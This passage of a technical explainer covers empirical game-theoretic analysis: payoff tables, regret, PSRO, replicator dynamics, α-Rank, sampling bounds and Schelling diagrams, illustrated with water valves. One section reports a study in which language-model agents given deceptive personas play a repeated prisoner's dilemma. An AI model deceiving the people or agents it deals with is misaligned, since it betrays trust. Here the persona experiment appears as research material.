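An agent may randomise, which for a valve means choosing one of its policies at random at the start of a run. Its expected payoff is then an average of entries in the table, weighted by how often each combination of policies comes up.

The analyst computes regret as before, but uses estimated payoffs and considers switches only to candidates in the table. A profile $\sigma$ is an approximate equilibrium, or $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, if $\epsilon_i(\sigma)\le\epsilon$ for every agent $i$. The threshold $\epsilon$ is in the same units as the payoffs. In a water network, an analyst might set it to 50 litres a day because a gain of that size is too small to matter.

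An exact equilibrium of the table has zero regret by definition, so it is more informative to test whether a policy outside the table would do better. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by training new best responses to the profiles being tested, adding them to the table and recomputing every entry from 1,000 simulations.

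Many analysts now automate the whole loop with *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses it to find strategies for attacking and defending computer networks. The loop starts with a few policies on each side and estimates a table of their payoffs. It solves the table for an equilibrium, trains one new policy per side against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, adds both to the table, and repeats. It stops when neither new policy improves on its side's existing policies.

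Solving a table of this kind takes milliseconds, and training each new policy takes one reinforcement-learning run of limited length. Filling the table takes most of the computing time, because every entry needs many full simulations and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of policies. With 40 policies on each side, there are 1,600 pairs to simulate.

### An example with two policies

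Suppose two identical valves can each run one of two trained networks, A or B, and the engineer has no idea how the networks differ. In five runs of A against A, valve 1 earns 2.8, 3.3, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.9, which averages 3. After similar runs of the other combinations, the engineer has this table:

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A earns** | 3 | 1 |
| **B earns** | 4 | 2 |

If both valves run A, each earns 3, but either could earn 4 by switching to B, so the regret of (A, A) is 1. If one valve runs A and the other B, the valve running A earns 1 and could earn 2 by switching, so the regret is again 1. If both run B, each earns 2 and would drop to 1 by switching, so (B, B) is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because a valve earns 1 more with B than with A whatever the other valve runs. Both valves earn less at this equilibrium than they would at (A, A).

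The engineer could not learn this from average scores alone. The average payoff per valve is 3 with two As, 2.5 with one of each and 2 with two Bs. These averages favour A, but they would be the same in a game where A always earned 3 and B always earned 2, and in that game (A, A) would be the equilibrium.

A tournament, in which each network plays against both, gives A an average of 2 and B an average of 3. This time B looks best, but the averages don't show that two valves using B would earn only 2 each. The averages don't determine the equilibria either. If A earned 4 against A and 0 against B, while B earned 3 against either, the averages would still be 2 and 3. But (A, A) would now be an equilibrium as well as (B, B), because a valve that switched to B while the other kept A would drop from 4 to 3. To find the equilibria, the engineer needs the separate payoffs, not just their averages.

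Suppose the engineer returns to the original table and trains a third network, C, which earns 2.6 against B. The regret of (B, B) rises from 0 to 0.6, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. The engineer has to simulate C in the remaining combinations and solve the table again. EGTA can test an equilibrium only against the policies tried so far.

### Counting the combinations

If $N$ agents can each run any of $S$ policies, there are $S^N$ profiles. When the agents are interchangeable, it matters only how many of them run each policy, and the number of distinct profiles falls to

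$$\binom{N+S-1}{N}$$

When 20 interchangeable agents each use one of three policies, a profile only needs to record how many agents use each policy. If the agents are lined up by policy, with two dividers separating the three groups, there are 22 positions and $22\times21/2=231$ ways to place the dividers, so there are 231 profiles. Without symmetry there would be $3^{20}$ profiles, or about 3.5 billion. At 1,000 runs per profile and one second per run, the simulations would take less than three days for 231 profiles and about 110,000 years for 3.5 billion.

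Agents are interchangeable only if they have the same options and payoffs, and each agent's payoff depends on how many others run each policy but not on which ones. A valve at the end of a long pipe may not meet these conditions. Analysts can still use symmetry within groups of similar agents. If ten farms and ten factories have three policies each, there are 66 ways to divide each group among its policies, which gives $66\times66=4{,}356$ profiles.

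Wellman and colleagues illustrate the saving with three bidders competing for three goods in a series of auctions. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings so far. Ten distinct profiles, each simulated 10,000 times, were enough to fill all 27 cells of the table. In the only pure equilibrium, everyone bids 30% and earns 51.5, while a bidder that switches to 50% earns 44.2. The equilibrium payoff is also the highest in the table, so an equilibrium can be good for the whole group.

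When there are too many entries to simulate even after using symmetry, analysts can estimate some of them. Suppose a fourth bidding rule offers 40%. Its payoff against two 30% bidders can be estimated by averaging the known payoffs for 30% and 50%, which gives 47.85. Simulation gives 50.48. The estimate is noticeably low, but both figures are below the 51.5 a bidder gets by staying at 30%, so no bidder gains by switching to 40% and the equilibrium holds.

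Analysts can also simplify a game by reducing the number of players. In *deviation-preserving reduction*, a player that considers switching strategies stands for one agent, while each of the other players stands for a block of agents. Wellman and colleagues cite work by Brinkman that used four or six players to analyse financial markets with up to 216 agents. The extra regret from the reduction was small compared with the variability of the simulated markets, but in the worst case such a reduction can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

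Checking a proposed equilibrium usually takes much less simulation than finding one. To test whether 20 interchangeable agents would all keep running A, the analyst needs only three of the 231 profiles: all 20 with A, 19 with A and one with B, and 19 with A and one with C. The check needs more entries when agents randomise, but often only a small part of the table. Lanier and colleagues show that once an attacker and a defender have tried all their policies against the ones the other side uses in equilibrium, errors elsewhere in the table can't affect either side's regret. If each side has 50 policies and uses four of them, the check requires 384 of the 2,500 pairs.

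### From pricing programs to supply chains

The method grew out of research on automated trading. In a 2001 dissertation, William Walsh used simulation to estimate the payoffs of bidding strategies in a game about forming supply chains. A 2002 paper by Walsh and colleagues at IBM was the first to argue explicitly for analysing the equilibria of games estimated this way. They studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and introduced the kind of table that lists only how many agents use each strategy. The method takes its name from a line of work at the University of Michigan. *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) presented that work as a bridge between game theory and simulation.

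Much of the early practice came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments that began in 2000. In its supply chain game, six programs each run a computer manufacturer for a simulated year, buying parts and competing for customers' orders. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) analyses programs that entrants released after the 2005 and 2006 tournaments.

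Each simulated game occupied seven processors for an hour. Six candidate programs in six positions give 462 profiles, so simulating each profile 28 times would have taken about 90,000 processor-hours. Jordan and colleagues instead grouped the positions into pairs and assigned one program to each pair, which left 56 profiles.

The results differed sharply from those of the 2005 tournament. A program called TacTex had won the final with an average profit of \$4.74 million, while PhantAgent had gone out in the semi-finals with an average loss of \$6.64 million. In the equilibrium that Jordan and colleagues found, a manufacturer would use PhantAgent 40% of the time, Mertacor 38% and TacTex only 11%.

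A tournament tries only some of the possible combinations of opponents, so its ranking may depend heavily on which programs happened to meet. But the simulations had biases too. TacTex could learn from one game to the next in the tournament, but the released version used in the simulations could not. The pairing also meant that every program always faced a copy of itself. Most programs did badly against copies of themselves, though PhantAgent was the least affected. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that entrants may never have designed their programs for that situation.

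An earlier study of the 2003 tournament, which they recount, found a trap much like (B, B). Programs had bought parts aggressively on the first day of the simulated year. Experiments that varied only this behaviour showed that aggressive buying was roughly an equilibrium and destroyed everyone's profits. One entrant, Deep Maize, blocked the others' first-day purchases, and this produced a new equilibrium in which all the programs earned more.

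The organisers also tried to remove the incentive by changing the rules. Their 2004 redesign failed, and a later analysis found that no reasonable storage charge would have discouraged the early buying. Their deeper changes to the suppliers' behaviour in 2005 seem to have worked. Designers of a water network could likewise use EGTA to test a new reward or rule before introducing it.

### How a population gets to an equilibrium, or doesn't

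A second branch of EGTA uses methods from evolutionary biology to study whether agents would reach an equilibrium and, if there are several, which one.

*Replicator dynamics* describes a large population in which successful policies spread. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that runs policy $i$ and $A$ is the payoff table, the share changes at the rate

$$\dot x_i=x_i\left[(Ax)_i-x^\top Ax\right]$$

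The first term in brackets is policy $i$'s average payoff against the current population, and the second is the average payoff of the whole population. A policy therefore spreads when its payoff is above average. The equation is also an idealised model of learning, formally related to simple reinforcement-learning algorithms such as Q-learning.

In the game with A and B, let $x$ be the share of A. Since B always earns 1 more than A, the equation becomes $\dot x=-x(1-x)$. The average payoff is $2+x$. A population that starts with 99% A moves towards B, and its average payoff falls from 2.99 towards 2, even though the policy that spreads at each moment is the one that earns more.

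If A earns 4 against itself and 0 against B, while B always earns 3, the game has two pure equilibria. When A's share of the population is $x$, A earns $4x$ on average, so it spreads if $x$ is above three quarters and dies out if $x$ is below that. Solving the payoff table shows that both equilibria exist, and the dynamics also show which starting points lead to each.

Analysts can use the same equation to search for equilibria. Jordan and colleagues found the 2005 mixture by starting all six programs with equal shares and letting the shares evolve. But the search can fail because the shares may cycle for ever, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. The results are also hard to follow by eye once a game has more than three or four policies.

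Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, developed a method for larger games that does not require play to settle down. They give each player a population of $m$ individuals that all run the same policy. Occasionally one individual switches at random to another policy, and the others may copy it if it earns more. Before the next random switch occurs, the new policy has either taken over its population or died out. If it earns $\Delta$ more than the old policy, it takes over with probability

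$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences in payoff influence copying. When $\Delta$ is zero, the probability is $1/m$. These probabilities determine how often the populations move from one profile to another, and so how much time they spend at each profile in the long run. Analysts rank the profiles, or the policies in them, by that share of time. They usually repeat the calculation with larger values of $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

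With $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the values in the paper's small examples, a single B in a population of As takes over with a probability of about 0.096, compared with 0.0007 for a single A among Bs. The populations therefore spend about 98.5% of their time at (B, B). In the game with two pure equilibria, they spend more than 99.9% of their time at (B, B), although (A, A) has the higher payoff. A player that switches alone loses 1 at (A, A) but 3 at (B, B), so random switches move the populations away from (A, A) much more easily.

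In rock-paper-scissors, the method gives each move a third of the time. The Nash equilibrium also gives each move a third, but as the probability that a player chooses it in any round. In the model of Omidshafiei and colleagues, the whole population plays rock until paper displaces it, then scissors displaces paper, and so on. The difference would matter in a water network because, if the valves cycle through profiles, the operator needs to know whether the plant runs dry in any of them. The operator can find out by simulating each one.

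The survey by Wellman and colleagues illustrates how α-Rank compares many policies with an application to 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero. Most of the top-ranked snapshots come from near the end of training, but the one taken after 86.4% of training ranks fifth, ahead of several that had trained for longer.

The method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of profiles, but the number of profiles grows very fast with the number of agents. The method also assumes that agents copy successful neighbours and only rarely try something new. Neural networks that learn by small adjustments to their weights may reach different outcomes.

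The theory behind this approach is still developing. In one kind of diagram, an arrow connects any two profiles that differ in one player's policy and points to the one where that player earns more. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of profiles where following the arrows can lead from any profile to any other in the set, but never out of it. It may be a single profile, such as (B, B), or a cycle. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), a survey of work on these diagrams, sink equilibria seem to predict the long-run behaviour of replicator dynamics better than Nash equilibria do. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a simple cycle that no arrows leave is stable under these dynamics.

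However, sink equilibria do not always match the long-run outcomes of replicator dynamics one to one. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) presents a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one long-run outcome, disproving a conjecture that each outcome contains exactly one sink equilibrium. The arrows record who gains from a switch when everyone plays a single policy, so they can miss paths that exist only when a population plays a mix of policies.

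Researchers have begun to apply these tools to language models. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has agents with neutral, deceptive and benevolent personas play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, and reports the average payoff per round.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral earns** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
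| **Deceptive earns** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent earns** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent persona earns the most against every opponent, so under replicator dynamics it takes over from any mixed starting point that includes it. The resulting population earns 1.90 per round, while an entirely neutral one would earn 2.33. But against neutral agents, the benevolent persona earns only 0.01 more than the neutral persona does. If more runs reversed that difference, an entirely neutral population would also be an equilibrium.

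## Errors from too few runs and from missing strategies

The result of the persona experiment could change with more runs, or if someone added a fourth persona that did well against the other three. Too few runs and a missing strategy can each cause errors even when the simulator is perfectly accurate, and they need different remedies.

### What a noisy table still guarantees

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with 100 randomly generated auction games, each with three bidders and three bidding strategies. They simulated each of the 27 profiles 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 times, and checked the resulting equilibria against payoffs from 10,000 runs. With 100 runs per profile, many of the equilibria were spurious, and these steadily disappeared as the number of runs grew. The spurious equilibria were partly due to the test, which accepted any profile whose regret fell below a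 threshold, because that threshold has to be loose when there are few runs.

An analyst can limit the effect of sampling error on the equilibria by estimating every payoff in the table to within some $\epsilon$ of its value in the true game. The true game is the one that infinitely many runs of the same policies in the same simulator would give. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that every equilibrium of the true game is then a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the table, meaning a profile with regret of at most $2\epsilon$. Conversely, every $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the table has regret of at most $4\epsilon$ in the true game.

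The proof is short. Let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s true payoff and $\hat u_i$ its estimate, and suppose that $\sigma$ is a true equilibrium. For any strategy $s_i'$ that the agent could switch to,

$$\hat u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})\;\le\;u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})+\epsilon\;\le\;u_i(\sigma)+\epsilon\;\le\;\hat u_i(\sigma)+2\epsilon$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because no agent gains by switching strategy at a true equilibrium. So no switch gains more than $2\epsilon$ in the table. Swapping $u$ and $\hat u$ shows that a profile with regret $\gamma$ in the table has a true regret of at most $\gamma+2\epsilon$, so an exact equilibrium of the table has a true regret of at most $2\epsilon$. The argument also covers agents that randomise, because their payoffs are weighted averages of table entries, and averaging errors of at most $\epsilon$ gives an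 error of at most $\epsilon$.

An analyst who lists all the $2\epsilon$-equilibria of the table will thus miss no true equilibrium, but may include some profiles that are only roughly stable. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that this leaves open how bad the worst equilibrium is, even when the estimated payoffs are accurate. A tiny error can add or remove an equilibrium, so the worst one in the table may be far better or far worse than the worst true one. A water authority therefore can't rely on the table to find out how badly off the town would be in the worst equilibrium.

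### How many runs that takes

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from its true value. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the table has $K$ of them, the analyst needs

$$m=\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

runs per profile to have all $K$ estimates within $\epsilon$ at once, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

In the example of 20 interchangeable agents with three policies, each of the 231 profiles needs one payoff for every policy in use, so $K=630$. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 2,027 runs per profile and about 468,000 in all, which would take between five and six days at one second per run. An exact equilibrium of the resulting table has a true regret of at most 0.1, a tenth of the payoff range. Halving this bound takes four times as many runs.

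The number of payoffs has much less effect on the accuracy of each one. If the 20 agents were all different, the table would have about 70 billion payoffs, but the runs needed per profile would rise only to about 5,700. The total number of runs would still be very large because there would be 3.5 billion profiles.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues offer a bound that does not depend directly on $K$ and uses *Rademacher averages*. The analyst gives each run a random plus or minus sign, averages the signed payoffs for each entry in the table, and uses the largest average to measure the noise in the whole table. This helps when payoffs rise and fall together. If a dry year lowers every valve's deliveries, thousands of payoffs contain little more noise than one does. But the bound has a larger fixed term, so it can beat Hoeffding's only if the table has more than $1/(2\delta^8)$ payoffs. At $\delta=0.05$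 that is 12.8 billion, so the bound does not help with a table of 630.

Larger savings come from measuring how noisy the payoffs are. Hoeffding's formula assumes the worst, that payoffs jump between 0 and 1. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, use Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance $v$ into account and needs at most

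$$m=2\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{3\epsilon}+\frac{v}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

runs. If payoffs typically vary by 0.1 from run to run, so that $v=0.01$, 217 runs per profile are enough. With the largest possible variance, 0.25, the formula asks for slightly more runs than Hoeffding's. Analysts rarely know the variance in advance, but they can estimate it from the same runs at the price of a somewhat looser bound.

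| Method, for $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$ | Runs per profile | Profiles | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2,027 | 231 | 468,237 |
| Rademacher, at the very least | 5,393 | 231 | 1,245,783 |
| Bennett, with $v=0.01$ known | 217 | 231 | 50,127 |
| Hoeffding, to check one chosen profile | 958 | 3 | 2,874 |

The last row covers an analyst who already suspects that all 20 agents will run A and only wants to confirm it. This takes three payoffs: the payoff to A when everyone runs A, and the payoffs to a lone agent that switches to B or to C. They must come from new runs, because if the analyst picked the profile for looking good in earlier runs, estimates from those runs are probably biased in its favour.

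### Spending runs where they matter

Analysts can also stop simulating some profiles early. Cousins and colleagues stop sampling a payoff once its estimate is accurate enough, so that most of the runs go to noisier payoffs. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues drop a profile once some agent would clearly gain by switching strategies, since such a profile can't be a pure equilibrium.

*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) shows with a counterexample that dropping profiles this way can break the guarantee given for a 2020 version of the method. An agent has two strategies, worth 2 and 1, and the target accuracy is $\epsilon=0.2$. The algorithm stops sampling the worse strategy early, when its estimate is 1.45, and later estimates the better one at 1.8. The worse strategy then appears to have a regret of 0.35, within the permitted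 $2\epsilon=0.4$, but its true regret is 1, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of $4\epsilon=0.8$. The guarantee for exact equilibria of the table still holds, but some tables have no exact pure equilibrium, so the analyst then has to rely on approximate ones.

Mishra and colleagues fixed the rule by making it slower to drop profiles. They tested the new versions on random two-player games with 40 strategies per player, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For small target errors, the new versions needed over 50% fewer runs than the method of Cousins and colleagues when looking for pure equilibria, and over 40% fewer when players could randomise.

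Another technique corrects for luck. In the supply-chain tournament, profits depended heavily on how much simulated customers happened to buy. Researchers estimated how profit varied with demand and adjusted each result for the demand in that run, which cut the amount of simulation they needed by up to half. Analysts could adjust for inflow in a water network in the same way, provided they know how inflow is distributed.

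All these guarantees are conservative. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues found that theirs held in nearly every test, even after they shrank the claimed error by more than a third. Wellman and colleagues describe a small auction game with payoffs spread over a range of 28 and only 20 runs per profile. Bennett's formula guarantees accuracy only to within about 5.6, which is too loose to be useful on that scale. They also tried the *bootstrap*, which resamples the existing runs many times to see how much the answer changes. It put the equilibrium's regret below 0.72 with 95% confidence, and the true figure was 0.01. However, the bootstrap offers no guarantee and can understate regret when rare events matter. A bootstrap from 20 runs is therefore not reliable enough for a water operator worried about the plant running dry in one run in a thousand.

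### A policy that nobody tried

More runs will never reveal a policy missing from the table. In the game with networks A and B, both valves run B at the only equilibrium, and each earns 2. Suppose the engineer now trains a stronger version of C than the one considered earlier.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A earns** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **B earns** | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **C earns** | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

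A valve that leaves (B, B) for C now earns 3 instead of 2, so the regret of (B, B) rises from 0 to 1. If both valves run C, each earns 2.5, and a valve that switched alone would drop to 2 with A or to 1 with B. (C, C) is the only pure equilibrium. Equilibria in which the valves randomise also appear. In one, each valve runs A a third of the time and C otherwise, and earns about 2.33.

Without C, the engineer would have underestimated how well the valves do. Leaving out B instead would have led to an overestimate. In a table of only A and C, (A, A) is an equilibrium with a payoff of 3 for each valve, but it stops being one when B is included. Omitting a strategy can therefore make a group look either worse or better than it is.

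Adding policies cannot lower the regret of a given profile, because it gives agents more alternatives to switch to. A regret computed from the table is thus a lower bound on the regret against all policies, apart from sampling error. But the analyst solves the table again after each addition, and the new solution may have higher regret against all policies than the old one. Wellman and colleagues give an example in which four strategies are added one by one, and the successive solutions have regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0 when judged against all four.

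### Training the missing policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) can search for missing policies automatically by alternating between solving the table and training new policies. Its *meta-strategy solver* picks the profile to train against, and its *response oracle*, usually a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the new policies.

If the search starts with only A, a perfect oracle would train against A and find B, which earns 4. The solver then picks (B, B), and training against B produces C. If the solver next picks (C, C), the search stops, because no policy in this example earns more against C than C's own 2.5.

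This way of training also avoids the moving-target problem, because only one agent learns at a time while the others keep their policies fixed. However, it requires a separate training run for every agent in every round. At 30 hours per run, the figure for Chu and colleagues' controllers, training agents for four valves would take 120 processor-hours per round, not counting the simulations needed to fill the table.

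Adding a policy also makes the table harder to fill. For the 20 interchangeable agents, a fourth policy raises the number of profiles from 231 to 1,771, and the number of runs required by Hoeffding's formula from 468,000 to about 4.4 million. Computing time used to add missing policies is then unavailable for reducing noise with more runs per profile.

A more serious weakness is that real oracles are imperfect. The formula for regret compares the current profile with the best of all possible policies, but the analyst can only compare it with the policy $\hat\pi_i$ that training produced:

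$$\text{measured regret}=\text{true regret}-\Big[\max_{\pi_i}u_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\hat\pi_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

The bracketed term is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, so it is never negative. Suppose training against B gets stuck on a policy that earns 1.9. Because this is less than the 2 that B earns, the engineer reports that (B, B) has no regret, although switching to C would have gained 1. A worse training algorithm therefore makes the group look more stable. The engineer can guard against this by training several times with different seeds and algorithms, and reporting the largest gain found as a lower bound on regret.

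The same caution applies to experiments that compare versions of PSRO. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) states that researchers can compute regret exactly only in small games with discrete choices, and have to estimate it with trained responses in larger ones.

Bighashdel and colleagues tried to reduce the number of runs needed for training. They record one set of runs in which all agents follow the current profile, and train every agent's new policy from those recordings. But the recordings may not cover what a successful deviator would do. If the valves' present policies always keep the plant half full, the data contain nothing about what happens when one valve drains it. The trained responses may then be poor, and the measured regret too low.

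The most effective remedies tested were to add deliberate variation to the agents' behaviour while recording, and to train each agent separately periodically. In Leduc poker, a small card game that researchers often use as a test, the version with added variation nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with far fewer training episodes. The version that also trained agents separately came closer still, but needed somewhat more training.

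### Choosing what to train against

Researchers call the problem of choosing which profile to train against *strategy exploration*. The choice determines which policies the search finds. Policies trained against an equilibrium of the current table, the obvious target, can become too specialised in beating it, so some solvers give every earlier policy a minimum share in the target. Others pick the profile with the lowest regret against all policies. This ensures that the best solution found so far never gets worse, but in tests it did not always work better than the alternatives. Wellman and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which solver suits which game.

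*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) observes that similar training targets tend to produce the same response. If a mixture of policies has a single best response, that policy is also the best response to any mixture close enough to the original. Its method therefore spreads the training targets widely to get varied candidates, then selects which to add.

The valves illustrate this, although their game is not zero-sum. If the target runs A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, B earns $2+2x$ against it and C earns $3-x$, so C is the best response whenever $x$ is below one third. Ten training runs against targets in that range would at best all find C, while ten against targets above one third would return B, which is already in the table. The engineer would do better to try one target from each range.

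Other recent work changes the oracle. *Code-Space Response Oracles* replaces the trained network with a policy that a language model writes as human-readable code. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) also applies PSRO's loop to programs written by language models. Readable responses would help an engineer understand why (B, B) fails. But if the language model fails to produce C, the estimated regret is too low, just as it is with a weak training algorithm.

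### When the simulator itself is wrong

More runs and better training bring the table closer to the simulator, but they don't reduce the gap between the simulator and the town's real water supply, which comes partly from a shortage of real data. Cousins and colleagues distinguish the number of simulator runs from the number of independent conditions, such as weather, that the runs draw on. A water company might have 40 years of inflow records. It can simulate each year with all 231 profiles as often as it likes, but it still has only 40 independent years. Even if the payoffs depended only on the inflow, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee estimates only to within 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company could fit a statistical model to the records and generate thousands of artificial years, but any mistake in that model would become part of the simulator.

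The proof about noisy payoffs applies to any two games whose payoffs are close, so it also covers simulator error. If the table's payoffs are within $\epsilon$ of the simulator's, and the simulator's are within $\eta$ of the real network's, then an exact equilibrium of the table has a regret of at most $2(\epsilon+\eta)$ in the real network. More runs can bring $\epsilon$ as close to zero as the budget allows, but they don't change $\eta$.

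Suppose two valves running C at once cause a loss of pressure that the simulator leaves out, so each really earns 1.8 instead of 2.5. If the other payoffs are right, a valve could gain 0.2 by switching to A, so (C, C) is not an equilibrium in the real network. Stronger training may make such errors worse, because a policy can earn a high simulated reward by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

To estimate $\eta$, the operator has to compare simulated deliveries with metered ones. The operator can do this for the policies the town already uses, but regret also depends on what a valve would earn by switching to a policy that the real network may never have run.

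## Schelling diagrams and the test for a social dilemma

A full payoff table for a large group is hard to read, even if it is accurate. Twelve agents with two policies each have 4,096 profiles, and every profile has twelve payoffs. An analyst who mainly wants to know whether the agents' incentives work against the group can simplify the table by sorting the policies into two kinds, *cooperate* and *defect*, and assuming that the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number of cooperators matters. Twelve agents then need just 24 payoffs, which can be plotted as two curves on a *Schelling diagram*.

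### Reading the two curves

Let $x$ be the total number of cooperators in a group of $N$ agents. $R_c(x)$ is the average payoff of the cooperators, and $R_d(x)$ is the average payoff of the defectors. $R_c$ is defined only for $x \geq 1$, because a group without cooperators has no cooperator's payoff to average. Likewise, $R_d$ is defined only for $x \leq N-1$.

An agent that switches its choice also changes $x$. If $k$ of the others cooperate, the agent earns $R_d(k)$ by defecting and $R_c(k+1)$ by cooperating, because cooperating adds it to the count. The diagram plots these two payoffs against $k$.

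Suppose four valves share a plant, with invented payoffs of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for $R_c(1)$ to $R_c(4)$, and 2, 4, 6 and 6 for $R_d(0)$ to $R_d(3)$.

| Other valves that cooperate, $k$ | Cooperating earns $R_c(k+1)$ | Defecting earns $R_d(k)$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Defect |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Defect |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | Defect |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | Cooperate |

A valve that switches alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1 when all four defect, and from 7 to 6 when all four cooperate, so both profiles are equilibria. No mixed group is stable, because each cooperator in it could gain by defecting.

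Each additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff, from 8 with no cooperators to 13, 18, 21 and then 28 with four. If two valves switch together from the all-defect equilibrium to cooperating, each one's payoff rises from 2 to 3, although either would earn 4 by defecting while the other cooperated alone. Once three valves cooperate, the fourth earns the most by cooperating too.

### The conditions, with fear and greed

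Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define a *sequential social dilemma* for any number of players. It consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one for cooperating and one for defecting, whose payoffs meet three conditions:

1. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect: $R_c(N)>R_d(0)$.
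2. A cooperator does better if all cooperate than if it cooperates alone: $R_c(N)>R_c(1)$.
3. Defecting pays, meaning $R_d(k)>R_c(k+1)$, for small $k$ (*fear*), for large $k$ (*greed*), or for both.

An agent may defect out of fear, because it expects the others to defect and doesn't want to be exploited, or out of greed, because it expects them to cooperate and wants to exploit them.

The four valves meet the conditions, since each earns 7 when all cooperate, compared with 2 when all defect and 1 when it cooperates alone. There is fear, because a valve facing three defectors does better by defecting too. There is no greed, because defecting on three cooperators earns 6 instead of 7. The dilemma therefore comes from fear alone, and it would disappear if each valve could rely on the others to cooperate. If $R_d(3)$ were 8 instead of 6, there would be greed as well. Defecting would then always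 earn more than cooperating, and the valves would be in a four-player prisoner's dilemma that trust alone could not solve.

Papers count cooperators differently, which can change whether a game qualifies as a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues count all the cooperators when they define $R_c$, but their second condition uses $R_c(0)$, which would be a cooperator's payoff in a group with no cooperators. They must mean $R_c(1)$, the payoff of a lone cooperator. They also write fear and greed as $R_d(i)>R_c(i)$, which makes sense only if $i$ counts the *other* cooperators. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeat this notation in *SocialJax*, a suite of test environments.

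A reader who takes $i$ to be the total would compare a defector with a cooperator in the same group. Among the four valves, defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group: 4 against 1, 6 against 3, and 6 against 5. The reader would wrongly find greed and miss the equilibrium in which all four cooperate.

### From hockey helmets to learned policies

The diagrams come from *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973), an economist's study of either-or choices that affect other people. It opens with an ice hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". If players would gladly wear helmets once enough others did, there are two equilibria, as with the four valves. But many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If they preferred to play without one regardless of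 what the others did, only a league rule would help.

Schelling treated this as a major division between problems. When people are stuck at the worse of two equilibria, they may only need to all expect a switch. If there is no better equilibrium to switch to, they need something like an enforceable contract. Which problem they have can depend on the size of the group. If one of the four valves leaves and the payoffs for each $k$ stay the same, the last row of the table disappears. Defecting then always gives a valve a higher payoff than cooperating, so the remaining three are in a prisoner's dilemma.

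Schelling chose the payoffs to illustrate types of situation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, estimated them by simulating trained agents. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different conditions, labelled the resulting policies as cooperating or defecting, and played them against each other to estimate four average payoffs:

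| Payoff | Situation | In the notation above |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Both cooperate | $R_c(2)$ |
| $S$ | The agent cooperates and the other defects | $R_c(1)$ |
| $T$ | The agent defects and the other cooperates | $R_d(1)$ |
| $P$ | Both defect | $R_d(0)$ |

Fear means $P>S$, and greed means $T>R$. The report's first game between two valves had both, with $R=3$, $S=0$, $T=4$ and $P=1$. Leibo and colleagues also required $2R>T+S$, so that two agents could not do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

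Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. A second game, Wolfpack, rewards two wolves for being close together when one catches the prey. Depending on the settings, it produced prisoner's dilemmas, games with only fear, or games with only greed.

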